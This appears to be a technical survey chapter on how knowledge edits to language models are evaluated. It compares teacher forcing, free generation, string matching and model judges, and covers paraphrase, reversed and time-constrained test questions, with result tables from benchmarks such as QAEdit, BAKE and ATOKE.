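Under teacher forcing, the model gets two of the three words in "the Northfield Gazette" right, a score of 67 percent. When it generates freely, it writes "the Guardian" and never gets to "Gazette". The two correct words are little evidence of an edit, because "the" is a natural word before a newspaper's name and "Gazette" is an easy guess after "Northfield". If the same thing happened with every answer in a benchmark, the model would score 67 percent without ever naming the right newspaper.

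This gap depends on partial credit. Teacher forcing makes no difference to the score for a one-token answer. For longer answers, a model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will also generate the whole answer by greedy decoding from the same prompt, because it predicts each token from the same correct text. A score of 100 percent is therefore good evidence of verbatim recall, but a score of 80 percent is ambiguous, since the model may get four answers in five completely right or miss one token in every five-token answer.

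Scores for unedited models show how much partial credit a model can get without knowing the answer. Gu and colleagues found that unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7 percent on the new zsRE answers with teacher forcing, but 18.1 percent when it had to generate them exactly. The amount of partial credit depends on the dataset. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a teacher-forced score of 26 percent for the same unedited model on its sample of zsRE, but only 0.9 percent on CounterFact, where an answer is often a single word such as "Paris".

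Teacher forcing was close to universal in the field until recently. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, reviewed the experiments behind 12 editing methods and found that only one, which puts the new fact in the prompt, was tested with free generation. Some papers now use a method between the two. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate freely but cuts the output to the length of the reference answer, then gives credit for each matching token. An early mistake can therefore affect later tokens, but partly correct answers still earn credit, and the cut removes whatever the model would have written next.

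### String matching and model judges

Another common approach, string matching, is to let the model write a fixed number of tokens and search the output for the answer. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked 200 such outputs by hand and found matches that were counted as correct but had nothing to do with the question. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and then, in a new paragraph, that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. Another question asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries. The model began its answer with "Lithium", which the case-sensitive search missed, but the output still counted as correct because "lithium" appeared later in a sentence about the electrolyte.

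Longer outputs give more opportunities for accidental matches. Pohl and colleagues found that false positives became more common beyond about 30 tokens, while correct answers were rarely missed if the model wrote at least 10. Their sample exaggerates the problem, because they took 150 of the 200 examples from cases where a match first appeared in the second half of a 64-token output. One simple remedy is to limit the output's length. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) allows only as many tokens as the longer of the old and new answers.

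String matching also accepts output that no reader would accept. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of which changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canadian. After edits with WISE, a method that keeps edits in a separate set of weights, the model completed "Frank R. Strayer is a citizen of" with "Canada" repeated five times. This output contains the answer, but the model also gave it when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

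To catch such cases, many researchers use a model judge, a second language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the output, and labels the output correct or incorrect. When Jung and colleagues replaced string matching with GPT-4o as judge, the score of their method, GLIME, fell from 83.0 to 77.5 percent. A judge also accepts correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, which exact match would reject.

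A weak judge, though, can be less accurate than string matching. Pohl and colleagues compared string matching and two judges with human ratings on four datasets, at an output length of 24 tokens. String matching agreed with the humans 88 to 92 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 90 to 96 percent, and the smaller Mistral-7B only 63 to 76 percent. Gu and colleagues add that judges are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and that outputs can run to 512 tokens when the answer has fewer than five. In their results, the judge gave the unedited model a higher score than exact match did (34.0 against 18.1 percent) and RLEdit a lower one (58.9 against 72.5), so switching to a judge can move scores in either direction.

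### How the choice of score reorders methods

The choice of scoring method can change how editing methods compare, because it doesn't always raise or lower all results by the same amount. Pohl and colleagues scored the same edited models in several ways, using 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and making 16 edits at a time. Besides MEMIT, they tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and two editors that work through the prompt. One of these puts all the edits in the prompt, and the other retrieves the four closest to the question.

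| GPT-J on CounterFact (%) | New answer beats old | Token by token | String match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| Retrieved edits in prompt | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| All edits in prompt | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| No edit | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors when the test compares two probabilities, third under string matching, and last when the test checks each token. CounterFact's standard score compares probabilities, so it happens to favour MEMIT. The unedited model scores a high 61.4 percent because these totals also include questions about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is correct.

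On RippleEdits, a benchmark about the side effects and consequences of edits, GPT-J scores lower unedited (35.3 percent) than with any of the four editors when the test checks each token. Under string matching, the unedited model scores highest (54.3 percent). This is partly because RippleEdits includes questions about what the model knew before the edit, which an unedited model answers correctly by design. Even so, a researcher who used only one of these scoring methods would recommend either all four editors or none, depending on the method.

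The problem comes from what each score rewards, so it isn't specific to GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the two models in this study, which are old and small.

### QAEdit and the fall from 96 to 38.5 percent

Yang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison between the usual way of testing edits and a more realistic one. They first built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three established collections: Natural Questions (3,610 real Google searches), TriviaQA (11,313 trivia questions) and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions). A typical question is who Grete Stern was married to, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. They used GPT-4 to identify each question's subject, which some editing methods need, and to paraphrase the question. Each item also includes an unrelated question to test whether the edit does damage elsewhere.

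Unlike CounterFact, QAEdit contains true answers, which a model may already know. The researchers therefore tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing, so that a correct answer would be evidence that the edit had worked. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, so earlier edits could not interfere.

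They compared two test procedures, which differ in four respects:

| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The bare question, as in the edit | The question after a task instruction |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Truncation | Cut at the length of the correct answer | Stop at a full stop, line break or end marker |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini as judge |

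The 38.5 percent average from the first section is the result for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit in the realistic test. FT-M, a version of fine-tuning, did best with 61.1 percent, followed by ROME (58.5), MEMIT (55.2), MEND (33.3), WISE (21.6) and GRACE (1.2). Most of the gap between the 38.5 percent average and the 96 percent in earlier papers comes from the change in procedure, though QAEdit is also somewhat harder than the older datasets. Averaged over all the models and methods, the usual test gave about 96 percent on each of QAEdit, zsRE and CounterFact, while the realistic test gave 39 percent on QAEdit, 44 percent on zsRE and 56 percent on CounterFact.

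### Why ROME held up and GRACE did not

The methods also fell by very different amounts. On zsRE with Llama-3-8b, ROME went from 99.6 to 82.0 percent and GRACE from 99.9 to 3.6 percent. To find out why, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied the four parts of the test separately. Their results for Llama-3-8b can be arranged so that each row makes one further change:

| Reliability on QAEdit (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
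|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Generate freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a model judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the model stop by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

GRACE lost most of its score when the prompt began with "Please answer the question". It applies an edit only when the model's internal activity closely matches its activity on the edited prompt. The extra words probably change that activity enough to prevent a match, so the model gives its unedited answer. ROME instead changes a weight matrix so that the subject's name triggers the edit, and the name is still in the prompt when an instruction comes first.

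GRACE kept 41.2 percent under teacher forcing but only 3.6 percent when the model had to generate its own answer. The first figure is close to what Gu and colleagues found for an unedited model on zsRE, so most of it was probably partial credit for tokens that any model could guess from the correct ones before them.

For the other four methods, the largest single loss came from letting the model keep writing after its answer, which accounts for 23 of the 43 points that ROME lost and 37 of the 80 that WISE lost. An edited model often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues mainly attribute the poor results of both GRACE and WISE to this kind of error. This explanation fits WISE, but GRACE had already fallen to 0.3 percent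 before the model could write anything extra.

The effect of each change depends on the others. With the bare question as the prompt, moving from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score by only 2 points and FT-M's by none, because the models got nearly every token right anyway. After a task instruction, the same move lowered their scores by 8 and 14 points. Requiring the model to stop by itself, however, mattered more with bare questions. FT-M scored 100 percent on them when the tester cut the output at the right length, and 20.2 percent when the model had to stop by itself. All the failed outputs began with the correct answer, but the judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as incorrect, so a model that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" twice failed.

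Whether that should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. The realistic test is a good measure of whether the model gives users a usable answer, but verbatim recall is narrower. When the test used the original wording and free generation, and the judge saw only the first few words, the five methods scored between 70.0 percent (WISE) and 100 percent (FT-M), with GRACE at 99.2 percent. Most single edits on Llama-3-8b therefore produced verbatim recall. The 38.5 percent figure shows that this recall often fails when the prompt changes slightly, or comes with text that spoils the answer.

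The exact sizes of these steps are uncertain. ROME ended at 55.6 percent on the 3,000 questions but scored 69.1 percent in the same realistic test on the full set. The difference seems too large to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### After 1,000 successive edits

Because people who maintain a model would want to edit it many times, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each model, one after another, and then tested all the edits. On QAEdit, average success in the realistic test fell to 9.3 percent. Most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5 percent, while the other methods averaged about 3 percent. ROME scored 0.1 percent or less on every model.

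The usual test missed some of the damage. WISE scored 80.2 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat in the usual test but 19.5 percent in the realistic test, and FT-M's scores on Llama-3-8b were 92.5 and 22.9 percent. The usual test did show the collapse of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which scored close to zero on most models.

A smaller experiment shows how the decline happens. The researchers used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but later edits disrupted it, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. Batch size also mattered. MEMIT did best when all the edits went in at once, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time and got worse as the batches grew. With 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8b, neither method reached 30 percent at any batch size tested.

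Newer methods perform better on long sequences of edits. After Jung and colleagues applied about 3,000 edits from a cleaned version of the MQuAKE benchmark to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME still scored 83.0 percent under string matching, and AlphaEdit scored 60.4. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 98.6 percent under teacher forcing but 20.1 percent in free generation. The free-generation test also put the prompt into a question-and-answer format that the edit had not used, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to teacher forcing.

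### Teacher forcing in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for teacher forcing. *EtCon* (2025) adopted the realistic procedure, in which a model judges complete outputs, and Jung and colleagues report results for both teacher forcing and free generation. In August 2026, Jeong and colleagues still used teacher forcing for their main results, although they cited the evidence that it overestimates success.

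The paper introducing KLOD defends scoring answers under teacher forcing partly because it is standard practice and allows comparison with earlier papers. It also checks whether this choice affected its conclusions. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, Llama3-8B-Instruct generated answers freely on 500 cases. Each output was cut at the first full stop or line break and had to match the expected answer exactly, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. KLOD scored 99.6 percent, compared with 99.7 percent under teacher forcing, and two other fine-tuning methods also stayed above 99 percent. AlphaEdit fell from 80.3 percent under teacher forcing on the full set to 66.6 percent under free generation on the sample.

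This defence is reasonable for methods that score close to 100 percent, since a perfect teacher-forced score guarantees a perfect greedy answer to the same prompt. It is weaker for methods with middling scores, as AlphaEdit's result shows. The check also used CounterFact, whose short answers leave little room for partial credit. A similar check on zsRE, where the unedited model already gets 26 percent of tokens right, would have been more demanding.

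Teacher forcing is also useful for measuring specificity, which Jeong and colleagues define as token-by-token agreement between the model's predictions before and after editing. Exact match against a correct answer would not measure this agreement. Teacher forcing makes the comparison cleaner because it shows the edited and unedited models the same text. Free generation is the better test of whether a model can state an edited fact, and it isn't difficult to run.

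### What a pass or a failure shows

Passing a strict test of verbatim recall shows that the edit can make the model produce particular words after a particular prompt. GRACE passes almost perfectly, but a short instruction is enough to undo its edits. The result also needs comparing with the unedited model's, because an unedited model can sometimes fill a gap from context. LLaMA-3 did this when it scored 62 on the cloze questions of Cao and colleagues before any editing.

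A model that passes a recall test may still choose its old answer when offered both. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose from options that included the old and new answers. After editing with RLEdit, the model generated the new answer in 72.5 percent of cases but chose it from the options in only 41.9 percent, compared with 33.7 percent before editing.

A failure can have several causes, and comparing scores helps tell them apart. If the output contains the correct answer when cut short but fails when scored in full, the model recalled the fact and then spoiled the answer. If the model does well under teacher forcing but can't generate the answer, it is probably going wrong at an early token, like the model that wrote "Guardian". A teacher-forced score no higher than the unedited model's suggests that the edit has no effect on that prompt. When Jung and colleagues asked about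 Strayer after 1,000 edits, the model edited with MEMIT repeated "United". It did the same for unrelated questions, which suggests general damage. The model edited with AlphaEdit replied in fluent English that it had no information about him.

A model that fails on the exact wording of an edited prompt may still have the fact. In free generation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 20.1 percent on the edited prompts and 38.9 percent on paraphrases. The edited prompts were unfinished sentences and the paraphrases were questions. The questions probably suited the test's question-and-answer format better.

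## Paraphrased questions

Two questions are paraphrases of each other if they would have the same right answer in every circumstance. "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2018?" and "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2020?" share the answer "Northfield Gazette", but they are not paraphrases, because their answers would differ if she had changed jobs in 2019. "What was the name of Mara Lindqvist's employer in 2018?" does paraphrase the first question, because the two would have the same answer whatever her career had been.

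Benchmarks are usually less strict. Cao and colleagues describe rank 2 questions as simple rewordings of the passage. The earlier rank 2 example, "Which newspaper did Mara Lindqvist write for?", leaves out the dates. It still has only one right answer because she later joined Harbour Radio, which isn't a newspaper, but it would have two if she had joined another newspaper instead. A tester who drops a date or a place should check that only one answer remains.

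### Kinds of paraphrase

Suppose an edit used the words "Mara Lindqvist reported for the". A tester could depart from them in several ways, roughly in order of how much changes:

- a reworded template: "Mara Lindqvist was a reporter at the"
- a different sentence form: "Which newspaper did Mara Lindqvist report for?"
- unrelated text in front: "The ferry was late again. Mara Lindqvist reported for the"
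- another style: "any idea what paper mara lindqvist was at??"
- an alias for the subject, such as "the UK" when the edit said "United Kingdom"

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because difficulty also depends heavily on how the editing method recognises a question. Adding text to the question makes most GRACE edits fail but few ROME edits, since ROME ties its edits to the subject's name. An alias replaces that name, so it should be a harder test for ROME than a change of style. Alias questions also require checking beforehand that the model knows the alias, because otherwise it will fail regardless of the edit.

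### The zsRE and CounterFact tests

The zsRE paraphrases are machine translations of each question into another language and back, and they tend to stay close to the original. CounterFact uses unfinished statements instead of questions. Meng and colleagues took two rewordings for each edit from hand-written templates. Most of these have unrelated text in front, so a CounterFact paraphrase usually combines two of the changes above.

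Both benchmarks usually score paraphrases the same way as edited prompts, zsRE by teacher forcing and CounterFact by comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test than CounterFact's, requiring the new answer to be the most probable of all.

Each of these scores is an average over paraphrases, so it doesn't show how the correct answers are distributed across facts. With two paraphrases per fact, a score of 50 percent could mean that half the facts pass both or that every fact passes one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid this by counting a fact as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions about it correctly.

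Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that could have appeared in their ordinary training data, so the study also measures the effect of rewording on unedited models. In 104 comparisons between questions close to the source text and more natural rewordings, they found no significant effect. If an edited model fails on a paraphrase, the edit is therefore a more likely cause than a general weakness with rewording.

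### Edits that depend on the wording

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared methods that do almost equally well on the edited prompts. They made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite in successive batches, then tested it on paraphrases that no method had used during editing.

| Score (%) | CounterFact, edited prompt | CounterFact, paraphrase | zsRE, edited prompt | zsRE, paraphrase |
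|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 76.7 | 76.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 85.1 | 78.7 |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 66.9 | 56.5 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 93.7 |

On CounterFact, three methods score at least 99 percent on the edited prompts, but their paraphrase scores range from 59 to 97 percent. Fine-tuning's score drops 31 points between prompt and paraphrase on CounterFact but doesn't drop on zsRE, probably because the zsRE paraphrases are closer to the original questions.

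The cause is unusually easy to see in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which looks up stored vectors at each position in a text for the short sequences of tokens that end there. At the end of Lindqvist's name, the sequence might be "reporter Mara Lindqvist" in one question and "did Mara Lindqvist" in another. Memory fine-tuning changes only the vectors that the edited prompt uses, so a paraphrase may look up others that were not changed. EngramEdit first has the model write several wordings of the request, then changes the vectors for all of them together. About 2 percent of the test paraphrases still used none of the vectors changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of EngramEdit's paraphrase failures.

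Most models have no such lookup table, but their edits can depend on wording too. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, tested edits to models that answer questions about pictures, using five probes that they describe as increasingly demanding. The probes begin with the original question, followed by a rewording of it and then the same question with a different photograph of the same subject. For the last two, the edit is a two-sentence description. One probe asks for the subject's name, and the other asks for a detail, such as a location, without naming the subject. A model judge checked the answers and whether any written reasoning relied on the edit. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL when the picture didn't contradict the edit:

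| Judged correct (%) | Original | Reworded | New photograph | Name from description | Detail from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 93.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 83.7 |
| WISE | 46.3 | 37.8 | 49.7 | 38.7 | 34.2 |
| GRACE | 91.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Edit in the prompt | 21.8 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 54.6 | 89.3 |

Only the reworded question is a paraphrase; the new photograph is more like an alias, because it identifies the same subject in another way. GRACE fails almost completely on both, while LoRA and fine-tuning still perform well. Each set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

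However, the scores don't support a single order of difficulty. Fine-tuning and putting the edit in the prompt both had their highest scores on the last probe. With the edit in the prompt, the model could copy the detail from the inserted text.

How badly GRACE fails also depends on how much the paraphrase differs from the original prompt. It scored 0.8 percent on CounterFact paraphrases in Yang and colleagues' tests, but 35 percent in Xu and colleagues' tests, which also used LLaMA-3-8B. Xu and colleagues' paraphrases of "Paris is the capital of" include "Paris, which is the capital of", which is close enough that GRACE might still match it to the original.

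### The reversed question

"Who reported for Harbour Radio in 2022?" asks about the same fact as "Which station did Mara Lindqvist report for in 2022?", but in reverse. It isn't strictly a paraphrase, because the answer is now Lindqvist, and it may have several answers, since a radio station can employ many reporters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that swapping two names gives a valid test only if the original fact supports the reversed question. The year adds another condition, so a test of reversal alone should leave it out.

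Language models have had trouble with questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in the training text, the model was right 96.7 percent of the time. When a question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 percent of the time. For facts that the model had learned with the name first, the right name was no more probable than a random one when the question gave the description. Training on 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, didn't help. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

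Later work points to word order in the training text as the main cause of the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, in which one block of a weight matrix stores forward facts and another would have to store the reversed ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block at zero. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models had learned inverse relations, and that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) had already reduced or, in some cases, removed the problem by adding reversed copies of the training text.

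The gap between direct and reversed questions is much smaller in recent models, at least for facts from ordinary training. Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that a model could complete in their original context. Without thinking first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of them when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Thinking before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

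That conclusion seems too strong. A reversed multiple-choice question lists the right subject among its options, so a model could check each option by recalling the fact forwards. Thinking may help similarly, by letting the model propose names and check them. Popular facts also tend to appear in both orders in training text, while an edit usually supplies only one order.

Edits show the problem far more clearly. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called BAKE, which asks reversed questions only for relations with a single answer in reverse. For other relations it uses yes-or-no questions. One edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", after which the answer to "What is the capital of England?" should be Paris. A later revision of the paper includes these results for LLaMA-3-8B:

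| Correct (%) | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| WISE | 98.6 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 41.2 |
| GRACE | 98.2 | 34.9 | 3.9 | 40.3 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 93.5 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

ROME and AlphaEdit answer more than 90 percent of the paraphrased questions correctly but almost none of the reversed ones. IKE, which puts the edit and worked examples in the prompt, gets about half of the reversed questions right. The yes-or-no scores are harder to trust because the right answer is always "yes", so an edit can raise the score just by making the model more inclined to agree. GRACE scores higher than ROME and AlphaEdit on the yes-or-no questions, although it fails most paraphrases.

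BAKE's reversed questions are also harder than those of Berglund and colleagues, because the model already has another answer. For example, it already gives London as the capital of England, and the edit never mentions London. But competition from the old answer can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues found that most editing methods left the probability of the new reversed answer unchanged or lowered it.

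Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, attribute this to the way ordinary models process text from left to right. When such a model processes the subject's name, it can't use the words that follow, so locate-then-edit methods attach the new fact to the name and whatever came before it. A reversed question doesn't contain the name. Masked diffusion models, by contrast, fill in missing words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. Guo and colleagues edited two of them with a method that stores one association from subject to object and another from object to subject. On BAKE, correct reversed answers rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent for LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent for Dream-7B.

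This shows that an edited model can recall the new fact in both directions. Because the method explicitly trains the reverse direction, the result doesn't show that the model inferred it. A tester should therefore check whether the editing method used reversed statements before treating a correct reversed answer as generalisation.

### Reciting a passage without its facts

For free-text edits, the edited prompt is often a broad question whose answer is the whole passage. Researchers usually score the answer with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) uses ROUGE-L to compare Llama3-8B's answers to original and paraphrased questions. On one dataset, AnyEdit, a method for long texts, scored 99.99 on the original questions and 43.33 on the paraphrases. Carefully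 configured fine-tuning scored 65.51 on the same paraphrases and 97.07 on those of another dataset, so the result again depends heavily on the paraphrases.

A model that recites the passage in response to a paraphrase may still be unable to answer questions about single facts in it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, using five editing methods, two models and three sets of passages, and editing one passage at a time. They asked each edited model the original question, a paraphrase where the dataset had one, and separate questions about individual facts. For Lindqvist, this would mean asking for an account of her career and then which radio station she worked for.

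| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage, original question (ROUGE-L) | Passage, paraphrase (ROUGE-L) | Single facts (ROUGE-L) | Single facts, full key phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100.0 | 96.5 | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| COIN* | 100.0 | 96.5 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 96.6 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| μKE | 97.5 | 90.9 | 25.9 | 19.6 |
| UnKE | 89.7 | 82.1 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

After fine-tuning with FT-M, Llama-3.1 reproduced the passage perfectly but gave the full key phrase for about a third of the single-fact questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same method scored 99.9 on the passage and 23.2 on the single-fact questions.

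Part of this fall may come from the scoring, since ROUGE-L can penalise a full sentence when the reference answer is a few words. The key-phrase measure doesn't have this problem and still shows most facts missing. Some errors are also plainly failures of recall. In one passage, Henry Feilden joined the local council at 25, but a Qwen2.5 model edited with COIN* answered 35.

Wu and colleagues trace the problem to teacher forcing during training. When the model learns the last sentence of a passage, it predicts each word with all the earlier sentences available as hints. Even before any editing, words late in a passage were easier for Qwen2.5 to predict than early ones, although they contained new facts too. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Training may therefore do too little to teach the later facts without the earlier sentences as context, and recall was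 worse for questions about facts further into the passage.

The proposed remedy, FOVEATED, makes the hints less reliable. It randomly shifts the positions the model assigns to earlier sentences during training and restores normal positions afterwards. Single-fact scores rose in all 30 combinations of method, model and dataset, by an average of 4.4 ROUGE-L points. This supports the explanation, but the gain is small compared with the gap. With LoRA on Llama-3.1, FOVEATED raised the share of answers containing the full key phrase from 43.8 to 56.8 percent.

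### Paraphrase scores and inference

A high paraphrase score shows that the model can recall the edited fact when a question is worded in different ways. It doesn't show whether the edit also affects answers to unrelated questions, or whether the model can reason from the fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports both paraphrase and reasoning scores for its own training method on Qwen3. On edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, the trained model correctly answered 96.7 percent of reworded questions but 83.0 percent of questions that required reasoning from the edited fact. When Qwen3 instead had the correct fact in its prompt, it scored 95.5 and 93.5 percent. The reasoning questions lowered the score by only 2 points when the model could read the fact, so most of the 14-point fall after training came from having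 to recall it.

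## Questions with a time or other constraint

A constrained question contains a condition that decides which of several possible answers is right. In "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2019?", the condition is the year. Lindqvist worked for the Northfield Gazette from 2016 to 2021 and for Harbour Radio from 2021 to 2023, so the right answer is the Northfield Gazette.

Changing the condition in a question can change the right answer, unlike rewording the question. A constrained question also differs from a multi-hop question because it doesn't require a further fact about something else. The model has to recognise that 2019 falls between 2016 and 2021, but it doesn't need to know anything about the Gazette. "Who owned Mara Lindqvist's employer in 2019?" does require a second fact, so it is a multi-hop question with a constraint.

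### Contrast pairs

Some questions include a condition that doesn't affect the answer. "Which newspaper employed Mara Lindqvist in 2019?" includes a year, but the passage mentions only one newspaper, so a model that ignores the year still answers correctly. A tester can check whether a condition matters by deleting or changing it. The year matters in "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2019?" because the question has two right answers without it, and changing it to 2022 changes the answer to Harbour Radio.

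A model can still get such a question right by luck, for example if it names the Gazette whatever the year. The remedy is a contrast pair, which is two questions that differ only in the condition and have different answers:

- "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2019?" (Northfield Gazette)
- "Who employed Mara Lindqvist in 2022?" (Harbour Radio)

The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly:

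pair score = (number of pairs with both answers right) / (number of pairs)

A model that ignores the year gives the same answer twice. It can score 50 percent if the tester averages the two questions, but its pair score is zero. Guessing at random between the two employers gives a pair score of 25 percent. The year 2021 would be a bad choice for either question, because Lindqvist changed jobs that year.

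The wrong answers also help to show what went wrong:

| Answer for 2019 | Answer for 2022 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Radio | Harbour Radio | The model ignores the year and gives the latest fact, or has lost the earlier one |
| Northfield Gazette | Northfield Gazette | The model ignores the year and gives the fact it knows best, or never learned the later one |
| Harbour Radio | Northfield Gazette | The model knows both employers but not when she worked for them |

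The tester can separate the two explanations in each of the first two rows by asking the model to list all of Lindqvist's employers. If the model names both employers, it has the facts and isn't using the date.

### Edits that erase the past

When a country gets a new president, the old answer is still correct for questions about earlier years. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ATOKE, a benchmark that tests whether edited models still answer such questions correctly. Each edit replaces a fact about one period with a fact about another, and the test questions cover both periods. One part of ATOKE has a single update per item, and another has two successive updates per item. Each of these parts has about 8,800 items.

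In *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) later used ATOKE to compare these results with those of three memory methods, including their own, TEMPLE-MQA. The other two, MeLLo and PokeMQA, store edits as text, break a question into simpler ones and retrieve the closest edit for each. In the table below, the memory methods held all the edits at once, while the other methods made one edit at a time.

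| GPT-J, correct (%) | Current fact, one update | Past fact, one update | Current fact, two updates | Past facts, two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80 | 2 | 72 | 0 |
| ROME | 100 | 2 | 99 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| ROME with METO | 100 | 20 | 100 | 23 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86 | 30 | 93 | 36 |
| MeLLo | 84 | 48 | 61 | 26 |
| PokeMQA | 91 | 62 | 73 | 41 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | 98 | 97 | 96 | 96 |

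After a single update with ROME, the model almost always gave the current answer, but it gave the right past answer only 2.4 percent of the time. The pair score can't be higher than the lower of the two scores, so it is at most 2.4 percent, even though their average of about 51 percent looks like partial success.

Yin and colleagues' remedy, METO, adds the dates to the editing objective, so that the edit must preserve the old fact as well as insert the new one. This helped, but the edited models still got most questions about the past wrong.

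A third part of ATOKE extends the period of a fact without changing the answer, as if Lindqvist had stayed at Harbour Radio until 2025. ROME scored 99.9 percent on this part. This is weak evidence that the model learned the new dates, because it can pass by naming Harbour Radio for any year.

### Dated questions of several steps

TEMPLE-MQA stores facts and their dates in a graph, so that a program can filter them by time. A language model converts every old and new fact into a subject, relation, object, start date and end date. It then turns the question into a chain of steps and a time period. At each step, the method discards stored facts about other subjects or from outside that period, and picks the closest match from the rest. If nothing matches well enough, the language model answers from its own knowledge.

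Ordinary retrieval compares the general meaning of the question with each stored fact, and a year has little effect on that comparison. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, ordinary retrieval fetched a fact from 2022 for the question "Who was the owner of Tom's company in 2020?"

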